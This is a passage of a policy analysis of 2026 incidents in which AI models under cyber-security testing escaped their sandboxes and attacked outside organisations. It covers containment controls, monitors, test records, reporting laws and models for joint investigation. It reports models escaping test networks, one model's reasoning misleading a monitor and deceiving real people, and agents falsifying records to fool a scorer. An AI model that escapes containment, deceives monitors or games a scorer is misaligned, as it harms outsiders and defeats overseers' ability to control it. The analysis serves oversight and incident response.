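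| Recheck fictional names against live domains | Models wouldn't have found a real company with the target's name | The malicious package on PyPI |
| Watch runs live | Someone could have ended attacks that lasted for hours | Harmful actions that look permitted |
| Keep a stop procedure | Staff could have ended every affected run quickly | Harm done before anyone noticed |

Anthropic wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The simplest check is to try to load an outside website from a machine in the test network. This would have exposed Claude Opus 4.7's direct connection, but not the route Mythos 5 found.

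Partners should therefore also have the model under test look for ways out of the test environment. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape. Its instructions are to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the environment has no internet access. Ideally the environment sits inside a second sandbox, so a model that gets out of the first is still contained. The evaluator then has to check the live environment again, because its settings may differ from those in the drill.

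The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also recommend using AI to test the controls, but only where an escaping model couldn't harm critical systems.

A drill like this is hard to fit into Irregular's usual 48 to 72 hours, because Anthropic would like partners to probe the sandbox at length before they begin. An evaluator could practise on an older model, but the older model might miss a route that the new one finds. A developer that wants a thorough drill therefore has to hand over the new model earlier.

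Blocking outbound traffic by default protects outsiders even if the drill misses something. The only permitted connection is to the model itself, and partners must keep the keys for it outside the environment, because a model that found them might be able to run more copies of itself unobserved. The block must also cover the target machines, because two of Anthropic's models got online through machines they were attacking.

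When a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator will decide together whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. UK AISI's July test would probably not have met this condition, since the institute had no monitoring designed to detect such runs.

### Unsolvable tasks and borrowed names

The prompt must now include the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Partners must also confirm that each challenge can be solved in principle, because a model that can't complete its task often tries other methods.

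This is easy when the evaluator has planted a weakness and knows where it is. It's much harder with ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30 to 40% of tasks are unsolvable. If that estimate applies to all 869 challenges, about 260 to 350 of them would break Anthropic's rule, and someone would have to find out which. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests on real products, the evaluator may not know whether a solution exists. Tests like these are useful because nobody has the answer in advance, but that also makes the rule hard to apply where models are strongest.

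Such tests are safer if the model has an approved way to stop. This worked when Anthropic replayed its internal research model's run.

Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, but searching for exact matches isn't enough, because in at least one run a model went on to a site whose name was only similar to the target's. An eight-letter name has 200 variants that differ by a single letter (8 positions × 25 other letters), not counting those with missing letters or different endings. Software can look these up quickly, but some will belong to real organisations.

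An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by registering the fictional company's domain. It could also use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no real site can have it. However, a capable model would recognise the ending and might behave differently. Neither precaution would have stopped the model that scanned roughly 9,000 addresses.

### Watching a run and stopping it

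For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that examines each action before it takes effect. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must also run continuous monitoring and give the monitor the evaluation's scope.

Anthropic asks partners to monitor the model's thinking as well as its actions and network traffic. But Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, so a cautious partner might run a second monitor without access to the reasoning. The agencies advise operators to treat anything a model writes as a possible attack on the monitor, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

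False alarms from monitors are a practical difficulty. If one run in 10,000 led to an incident, roughly the upper limit of Irregular's experience, a monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of ordinary runs would stop about 100 ordinary runs for every real incident it caught. If it tended to stop the most persistent runs, the test would also understate what the model can do. An evaluator with a deadline would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Sealed tests largely avoid this problem, because any unexpected outside connection is a reason to stop.

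The agencies want affected runs to shut down automatically and similar agents to pause. Operators should also have a policy for shutting down when a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it. Before restarting, they should replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Before OpenAI approved new experiments in July, a replay might have shown it that agents could still exchange messages through its repaired software store.

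### What Irregular has changed

Irregular says it is expanding manual review of what models do, adding layers of detection, and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with customers. Its August report gives no completion dates for these changes.

The same report promised a white paper on internet access and other aspects of good practice in cyber evaluations, but Irregular doesn't appear to have published it. Anthropic's rules cover many of the same topics, but they bind only Anthropic's partners.

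Irregular works for several developers, so it can either apply its strictest client's rules to all of them or maintain different settings for each. Separate settings would give its staff more chances to make mistakes. A common set of rules would be safer, and the white paper would be an obvious place to propose one.

Anthropic hasn't said whether it inspects its partners' environments or takes their word that they comply. In July it promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors. A developer that relies on a signed commitment would be in much the same position as before the incidents, when it believed the environments were offline.

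### A record of each test's set-up

According to a commentary in SC Media, ordinary contracts for security tests list the targets, the excluded systems and the conditions for stopping, but their weakness is that they assume the environment works as both sides think it does. The commentary proposes that the evaluator keep a dated record of the environment used for each run, so that a client can later find out whether its own runs used a faulty version.

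Suppose a developer commissions 1,200 runs of the payroll exercise, with its five machines. The evaluator's record might look like this.

| Item | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1–400 | 401–800 | 801–1,200 |
| Date | 3 August | 12 August | 21 August |
| Environment version | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Intended internet access | None | None | None |
| Machines tested for outside connections | All five | Starting machine only | All five |
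| Connections found | None | None | None |
| Company name last checked | 3 August | 3 August | 21 August |
| Model and filters | Preview model, filters off | Preview model, filters off | Preview model, filters off |
| Services shared with other clients | Software store | Software store | None |
| Location of logs and transcripts | Archive A | Archive B | Archive C |

In October, while testing another client's model, the evaluator discovers that version 4.2 let the payroll server reach the internet. The developer can tell at once from the record that the fault affected 400 of its runs. It can also see that nobody noticed because the check before the second batch covered only the machine where the model started.

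The developer doesn't yet know whether its model attacked anyone. The evaluator has to search the network logs of those 400 runs for outside connections, and then someone has to read the transcripts of any runs that made them. This is much less work than searching all 1,200.

If the record had listed only the intended settings, the three batches would have looked identical. This is a real risk, because Anthropic and Irregular both believed the faulty environments were offline. The useful entries are the version number and the check results. The evaluator's software should create a new version number whenever anything changes, since staff working to a 48-hour deadline may forget to do so.

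If the test environments had had version numbers, Anthropic could have asked Irregular in July for every run that used an affected environment, and might not have missed the January incident.

### Notice of faults found later

SC Media also argues that an evaluator should have to warn every client whose runs used a faulty environment, even if it found the fault during another client's test. Contracts usually require notice only when something happens to a client's own data, credentials or systems. The warning would list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside traffic, and the evidence nobody had yet examined.

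The duty could be limited to serious faults in systems the client's runs had used, so that clients wouldn't hear about every minor bug. Clients would also be entitled to have the evaluator check their past runs against the faulty version.

A contract could require evaluators to give warnings like the one Irregular gave OpenAI, and to do so by a deadline. Without such a requirement, an evaluator has some reason to delay, because it must admit the same mistake to several customers at once.

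The right to have old runs checked is useful only if the records still exist. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. The earliest incidents Anthropic reported in July date from April, and it notified the affected organisations on 27 July, 88 to 117 days later. It found the January incident only in August. By then, a victim that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had no January logs of its own to compare with Anthropic's account.

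An evaluator therefore needs to keep its records for much longer than 90 days, perhaps years. The agencies recommend preserving the model's files, the test environment, the logs and the actions that a control rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. But long retention is a problem when the transcripts contain stolen personal data, as those from the Opus 4.7 runs may. The parties could remove the data from the transcripts and keep a sealed copy of the originals for investigators. They should decide this before an incident, because a company that deletes records during an inquiry will look like it's hiding something.

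### Sharing transcripts

Irregular wants rules for sharing transcripts to be set in advance, and those rules would have to protect confidential material. A transcript may reveal how an unreleased model reasons. A developer will want to keep that from competitors, so it is risky to store the transcript with an evaluator that also works for them. The transcript may also contain working attacks and the victim's passwords.

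Different recipients need different parts of the record of the model's actions and reasoning. The evaluator needs the actions and their times to match against its network logs. The attacked organisation needs to know what the model did to its systems and which credentials it took, but probably doesn't need pages of reasoning. An outside investigator needs the whole record. A contract could define these versions in advance and set a deadline for each, so that the parties don't have to negotiate while a victim is still exposed.

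The agencies recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with responders at affected organisations, and sharing lessons with other developers and evaluators. But lawyers may discourage this sharing. The agencies don't address legal privilege, and National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate so that the findings stay protected. A company that applies this advice too broadly could make it harder for its contractor to investigate. It would be better for both sides to agree that transcripts and logs are ordinary business records that either can use, and to reserve privilege for legal advice.

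ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May NIST workshop of more than 400 people called for contract terms on audits, incident notices and evidence. NIST is now considering changes to its main guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one possible new part would cover AI systems that cause harm through malfunction or unintended actions, even when nobody has attacked them.

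None of these contracts would directly protect the organisations that models attacked, because those organisations hadn't signed them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their agreements with AI providers require notice of an incident that begins in a vendor's environment and reaches theirs. Such a requirement would help an existing customer, but not a small website whose only connection to the test is its name. The developer and evaluator could promise each other to notify any outsider within a fixed time, but the outsider might be unable to enforce the promise.

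### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

The law could protect those outsiders, but most of the new AI rules focus on much greater harm. In August, *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) noted that no law required developers to search their old tests for attacks, as Anthropic had done.

The EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, a first report is due within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model and within 15 days for serious harm to property.

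A failure at a contractor could count as a serious incident, because the Act defines one by the harm it causes, not by who owned the computers. The harm must be serious, though, and stealing a company's credentials or deleting one account might not qualify. It's also unclear how the duty applies to a model the developer has never released in Europe, such as Anthropic's internal research model.

If the five-day limit had applied to the incidents Anthropic identified on 24 July, its first report would have been due on 29 July. Anthropic says it told Irregular, PyPI and the affected organisations, but does not mention reporting the incidents to a regulator.

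The Code also requires signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models. There are two exceptions: the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory has looked for a suitable evaluator and not found one. Few organisations can do this work, so a developer could plausibly rely on the second exception.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty covers incidents involving the developer's models, so it could include an incident at a contractor. But most categories of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe,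 and nobody has reported anything of that kind from the Irregular incidents.

One category of incident in SB 53 requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out that behaviour are exempt. The agents that falsified records during OpenAI's ExploitGym runs seem to have come closer to this category than Anthropic's models did, although the agents were trying to fool a scorer and the added risk would be debatable.

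SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, and to say in their reports on new models how much those evaluators were involved. It doesn't require any developer to hire outside evaluators.

New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The final version closely follows California's approach, so it may not cover a break-in that injures nobody either.

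### Audits and liability

A developer with no duty to report an incident can still be sued over it. California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a test like Irregular's, the rule would apply to both companies, because one developed the model and the other used it.

AB 316 doesn't specify how a developer and an evaluator would share the blame. Each can still argue that the other was at fault, or that it couldn't have foreseen the harm itself. Mercer writes that it is unsettled whether the developer, the evaluator or both have the main legal obligation to the organisations that the models attacked. A dated record of the test set-up would be useful evidence in such a dispute, so a company that expects to be sued may be reluctant to create one.

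Two other California bills concern outside evaluators. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither passed in 2025, and a California bill passed in 2026 would normally take effect no earlier than January 2027.

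An audit could find a fault that reporting rules miss, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for someone to be hurt. Under a law that requires audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, their usefulness would depend largely on whether the auditor had to examine contractors' test environments. An audit limited to the developer's own computers would have missed all the incidents at Irregular.

In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. They did not agree on uniform rules for those evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds its own condition that evaluators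 shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

### The federal definition of an incident

The agencies' October practices come closest to covering what happened at Irregular. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to, and so breaks the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The incident need not cause injury, and the examples include an agent that exploits a weakness created by human error. The definition would therefore probably cover an attack through a connection that someone left open by mistake.

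The practices also cover near-misses, so an open connection might be reportable even if an evaluator found it before any model had used it. Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't the final target, and should voluntarily tell NIST and the National Security Agency what the agent did and why.

The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If so, a developer or evaluator that ignored them could find it harder to defend itself in court.

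A TechRadar writer objects that the agencies wrote mainly for the companies running the agents and offered little to victims. For example, under the practices, an operator should revoke the stolen credentials it controls. The victim has to cancel the rest, and can do so only if someone tells it about the theft in time.

The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Who must act | Who receives the report | Could a contractor's failure count? | Status in December 2026 |
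|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, if the harm is serious | Act in force; Code voluntary |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | Yes, but usually only with injury or catastrophe | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | State officials | Probably, with similar limits | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
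| California AB 316 | Anyone sued over harm from AI they developed, modified or used | Nobody; it applies in lawsuits | Yes | In force |
| Federal agencies' practices | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Affected parties, NIST and the National Security Agency | Probably | Voluntary |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses their practices | Not specified in NPR's account | Voluntary |

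Congress has considered going further. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. ExecutiveGov describes the board as non-regulatory, so it could presumably explain a failure like Irregular's but not order anyone to fix it.

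## The argument for joint investigation and its limits

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in July 2026, it thanked Irregular and said it believed such collaboration was "increasingly critical to ensuring safe, rigorous evaluation of models". Five days later, OpenAI called its own work with Irregular "essential". Neither company explained why. Both expected to keep using outside testers, so they had some interest in describing the relationship warmly, whatever its merits.

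The events of 2026 support a fuller argument than either company made. It has four premises:

1. The developer and the evaluator each hold evidence about a failed test that the other lacks.
2. Neither can replace the other's evidence quickly enough to protect the people affected.
3. Several developers use the same test environment, so a fault that one of them finds has probably affected others.
4. A score means what it seems to mean only if the environment worked as the evaluator described it.

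If these claims are all true, a developer and an evaluator that investigate separately will work more slowly, miss incidents and misread their results, so they should investigate together.

### How well the premises fit the 2026 cases

The incidents at Irregular fit the claim about divided evidence well, because Anthropic had the transcripts and the models while Irregular had the settings and the network logs. The evidence was divided differently at UK AISI, which had run the test on its own machines and could count the unapproved actions by itself. It needed Anthropic only later, to address whether Claude Mythos 5 would do the same thing again. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit the claim at all, because OpenAI ran that test internally and the victims had the missing evidence.

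The need for speed only partly supports joint investigation, because it is a good reason to share evidence in the first few days but a poor reason to agree on an explanation then. Anthropic found its first three incidents in two days without Irregular's help, and it eventually made up for not knowing which tests had been online by searching far more transcripts. But only Irregular could switch off the environment for every client, and it warned OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. Explaining the models' behaviour was less urgent, and rushing it did some harm, since Anthropic had to revise its July diagnosis in September.

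The third premise has the most support, because models from four developers got online from Irregular's environments. Pooled records also make a rare fault easier to notice. Suppose a fault leads to an attack in one run out of 10,000, and four developers each commission 2,000 runs. The chance that a given developer's transcripts include an attack is about 18% (1 − 0.9999^2,000), compared with about 55% for the contractor's full set of 8,000. So a developer that finds nothing in its own records can't assume that the environment is safe. However, a prompt warning from the contractor would give the other clients most of the benefit, even if they took no part in an investigation.

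The premise about scores supports the "rigorous" part of Anthropic's claim, while the others mainly concern safety. A faulty environment can make a score too low or too high. Suppose a target breaks down in 20 of 100 runs and the model solves 40 of the remaining 80. The evaluator records a success rate of 40%, although the model succeeded in half the runs in which the target worked. In the ExploitGym runs, the score could have been too high, because agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without using the specified weakness, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them.

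Anthropic's new rule that testers must confirm a task can be solved should prevent some misleading scores in future. But neither Anthropic's July report nor OpenAI's August statement says whether the open connections affected any scores the companies had already relied on. To correct an affected score, the companies would need the evaluator's record of what was working and the transcripts of what the model did.

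Anthropic's claim that this is "increasingly" the case is also plausible. UK AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but the same set-up became dangerous as models improved. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may change as models get stronger. If so, future failures would be harder to explain from the settings alone, and evaluators would more often need the developer's knowledge of the model.

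The premises give the developer and the evaluator a reason to hand over their evidence, but they don't justify the conclusion that those two should decide what it means. A third party with both sets of records could judge what caused the failure, how serious it was and how much to publish. Most objections to joint investigation are objections to leaving those judgments to the developer and the evaluator.

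### Objections and replies

One objection to joint investigation is that the parties would be judging themselves. Anthropic and Google have each explained their own incidents in ways that suited them. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment. Google said its own case wasn't misalignment.

Conflicting interests can make a joint investigation more reliable when the dispute is about blame. A developer would rather blame the environment and a contractor would rather blame the model, so each has a reason to check the other's story. This safeguard is much weaker when both sides prefer the same answer. Both want testing to resume, and neither gains from a high count of incidents. Irregular's most obvious defence was that the models had behaved badly, but it said instead that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular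 model, which was convenient for its customers. The January incident came to light after the joint review with Irregular had ended, when Anthropic was collecting records for METR.

Irregular is also paid by the companies it might have to criticise. Anthropic says its independent evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally, a standard that a paid contractor would struggle to meet. In Irregular's favour, a firm with several large clients can't safely hide a fault to please one of them, because it could lose the others if they found out. It also promptly told OpenAI about a mistake Irregular had made. But this pressure only encourages a contractor to be honest with its clients, and does little to make it tell the public something that all its clients would prefer to keep quiet.

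Replacing the contractor with a nonprofit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR uses the access and tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that withdrew them would disrupt more than a single evaluation. If a contract required both sides to share records and publish findings, the evaluator wouldn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill after each failure, though the developer could still decline to renew the contract.

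Another objection is that a joint inquiry can publish only when its slowest member is ready. Irregular said it had timed its report to follow its customers' statements, and Google's came a month after that. Waiting can be justified, because an early account might lead attackers to a website that its owner hasn't yet repaired.

But parties can share evidence without publishing together. Anthropic made its public disclosure three days after it told Irregular. UK AISI detected its problem on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI published its account the next day. An agreement could set a date after which each party may publish the facts it has and leave the explanation for later. That would answer most of the objection, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up private warnings. UK AISI took six days to tell OpenAI, which suggests that even a public body with no customers to protect needs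 a deadline for warning others.

Lawyers have other reasons to object to joint investigation. In August The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any of the attacked organisations were considering legal action, and whether law enforcement had contacted the companies about possible computer misuse offences. None of the four companies answered. A company that might face a lawsuit or prosecution could reasonably write down and share as little as possible.

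Sharing the logs and transcripts adds less legal risk than it might seem, because they already exist and a court could order the company to release them. Legal risk would do more harm by discouraging candid analysis, such as an engineer's note that the team should have tested the connection in April. Only a change in the law could stop a victim from using that note in court, because a contract between the developer and the evaluator doesn't bind a victim who hasn't signed it.

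Shared evidence may also leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole an API key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

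This objection is stronger against some kinds of outside work than against incident investigations. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to protect details of its research that could help competitors. Transcripts of a few failed hacking runs would probably reveal much less of this information, and Anthropic has published one of them. A joint inquiry also exposes the evidence to fewer new people than an independent one would.

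The shortage of skilled evaluators is a practical argument for letting the parties investigate. The Decoder reports that METR's May study of four developers documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. One team spending eight weeks on each incident, the period in METR's agreement with Anthropic, would need almost seven years. Developers can find investigators far more easily than METR, which has a staff of about 35. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security work after its incidents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

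The shortage also limits joint investigations, because an evaluator's staff can't investigate one test and run the next at the same time. To widen the pool of evaluators, Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture and begun early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which has been the victim of an AI attack. Jacob Krell, quoted in Global Security Mag, says Anthropic's programme should be judged by whether the number of embedded researchers grows with the models' capabilities.

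The Hugging Face investigators lost much of their time to incomplete data, so more staff wouldn't always have been the answer. Quicker access to data would let the existing evaluators handle more cases, but they would still have to leave most of those 44 incidents to the companies involved and investigate only the worst themselves.

### What air accident investigators do differently

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents under rules that separate supplying facts from drawing conclusions. Part 831 of Title 49 of the federal regulations lets the board name companies as parties if their staff, activities or products were involved and they can provide qualified technical people. The aircraft's manufacturer is usually a party. Lawyers can't represent a party, and neither can anyone who also represents insurers or people claiming damages.

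The parties' engineers join working groups led by the board's staff and help establish what happened. The parties may also submit proposed findings, but the board itself analyses the evidence, decides the probable cause and writes the report.

Manufacturers take part because they know how the system was supposed to work, and Irregular would have to take part for much the same reason. If AI incidents followed these rules, Irregular would explain its network and supply the logs, and Anthropic would supply the transcripts and rerun the model. Neither company would decide how many incidents there had been. A lead investigator would receive the two incompatible descriptions of the scenarios and could question both companies and publish one answer.

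The rules also address some of the objections to shared inquiries. Parties can't release information from an investigation without the board's approval. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a panel that had blown out of a 737 Max, after the company discussed the inquiry with journalists. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can use factual material its investigators collected. An engineer who helps with the technical work therefore has less reason to worry that the board's conclusions will decide a lawsuit against the company.

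The main flaw in the comparison is that the board has legal powers METR lacks. The board can enter premises, examine records and issue subpoenas, while METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it. OpenAI had encrypted the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could not make the company restore it. The board can't order a manufacturer to change a design, so its influence comes mainly from getting the evidence and explaining it publicly. An AI investigator that couldn't get the evidence would have trouble explaining it.

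Air crash investigators also start with better information. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, while AI developers and evaluators largely choose what to record. Air crashes are hard to hide, but an AI accident board would have had nothing to investigate until Anthropic looked through its transcripts and reported what it found.

### What resident bank examiners can do

Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares METR, have even greater legal powers. Under Title 12 of the United States Code, examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. Regulators can fine a bank, order it to stop an unsafe practice and sometimes remove its executives. METR can publish a critical report but cannot force Anthropic to act on it.

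Some less dramatic banking rules would be more useful for cyber evaluations. For example, a bank can show its examiners legally privileged documents without giving up the privilege against anyone else. METR's access to Anthropic excludes privileged material.

When a bank pays another company to provide certain services, the law also lets bank regulators examine those services as though the bank were performing them itself. An examiner with similar powers at Anthropic could have inspected Irregular's network. METR's embedded employees can read Anthropic's correspondence with a contractor if their access covers it, but they would need the contractor's agreement to investigate further.

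The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees on those banks. This doesn't make it a contractor, because a bank can't withhold the fee after a bad examination or hire a more agreeable regulator. An AI developer can stop paying an outside evaluator, which is a bigger problem than the payment itself. A levy that every developer had to pay into a common fund would remove much of the pressure this puts on evaluators.

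METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings on Anthropic without the company's approval. Banking law keeps examination reports confidential, so the public usually doesn't learn what the examiners found. Anyone who wanted to copy the banking system would have to decide whether stronger powers were worth giving up public reports.

Bank examiners also have established standards to apply, such as how much capital a bank must hold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI has no equivalent yet. Companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, so she thinks talk of auditing and verifying puts "the cart before the horse". Her point applies fully to the question of why the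 model attacked, but less to a test environment, where an examiner can check whether a machine reaches the internet.

### Which investigation suits which failure

The developer and the evaluator can investigate together, without outsiders, and publish one account. This is the best arrangement for a fault that stayed inside the test, such as the misconfigured router in UK AISI's Zero Energy network, where nobody outside was at risk and the main question was what the scores meant. It is also the only practical arrangement in the first hours of any incident, when someone has to close the connection, preserve the records and warn other clients. The two parties can do this before they agree on why the model acted as it did.

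A developer and an evaluator can also investigate jointly and have an outsider check the result. How much the check adds depends on what the outsider sees. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer with only the company's report can find weak reasoning and cannot find evidence that the company has overlooked. A reviewer who had only Anthropic's July account of its incidents could not have discovered the January incident.

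An effective reviewer needs the original records and the freedom to choose a sample from them. The Hugging Face investigators exposed the gaps in OpenAI's data this way. For its report on the attack, OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, help validate its understanding. An adviser can catch technical mistakes, but one chosen by the developer may be reluctant to contradict it in public. Outside review is probably enough when a failure reached other people but did little damage, and the basic facts aren't in dispute.

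For more serious failures, an outsider should lead the investigation and the parties should assist. According to The Decoder, METR holds that independent researchers should ideally investigate the worst incidents themselves, or at least review the investigations in depth. Outside leadership matters most when the parties give conflicting accounts, or when a model may have understood that it was causing harm. In the second case, the developer is judging its own training, and the evaluator usually doesn't have enough access to the model to challenge that judgment.

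The lead investigator depends on evidence that someone else has kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and hand them over on request. In a test like Irregular's, the evaluator would have to do the same. OpenAI supplied transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which Redwood Research called an excellent precedent. But OpenAI chose the questions, so the inquiry only partly fits this design.

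The main failures of 2026 would divide roughly as follows.

| Failure | Suitable investigation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured router in Zero Energy | Joint | It affected the meaning of the scores but nobody outside the test |
| Models' actions against outsiders during UK AISI's July test | Joint, with outside review | UK AISI found no resulting harm and published detailed counts, but was judging its own set-up |
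| Attacks from Irregular's environments | Independently led | Models took real data, and the companies' accounts conflict |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Independently led | The developer ran the test, and its models coordinated a serious attack |

The Record reports that UK AISI has committed to an independent review, which fits its place in the table. However, the case is borderline. Mythos 5 deceived real people, so an investigator concerned mainly with the model's behaviour could reasonably ask to lead.

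The parties would have to agree in advance on what triggers an outside inquiry, because after an incident each would have reasons to think its own case wasn't serious enough for one. Two clear triggers would be the theft of an outsider's data and the parties' failure to agree within a few weeks on how many incidents occurred.

Under this division, evaluators would have had to lead two inquiries into the failures in the table, which seems manageable even with so few evaluators. But there would be only two if a single inquiry into Irregular's environments covered all four developers. Its investigators could count each victim once and tell the owner of the shared target which models had done what. METR's agreement covers only Anthropic's four incidents, and METR has no power to make OpenAI, Meta, Google or Irregular join a wider investigation.
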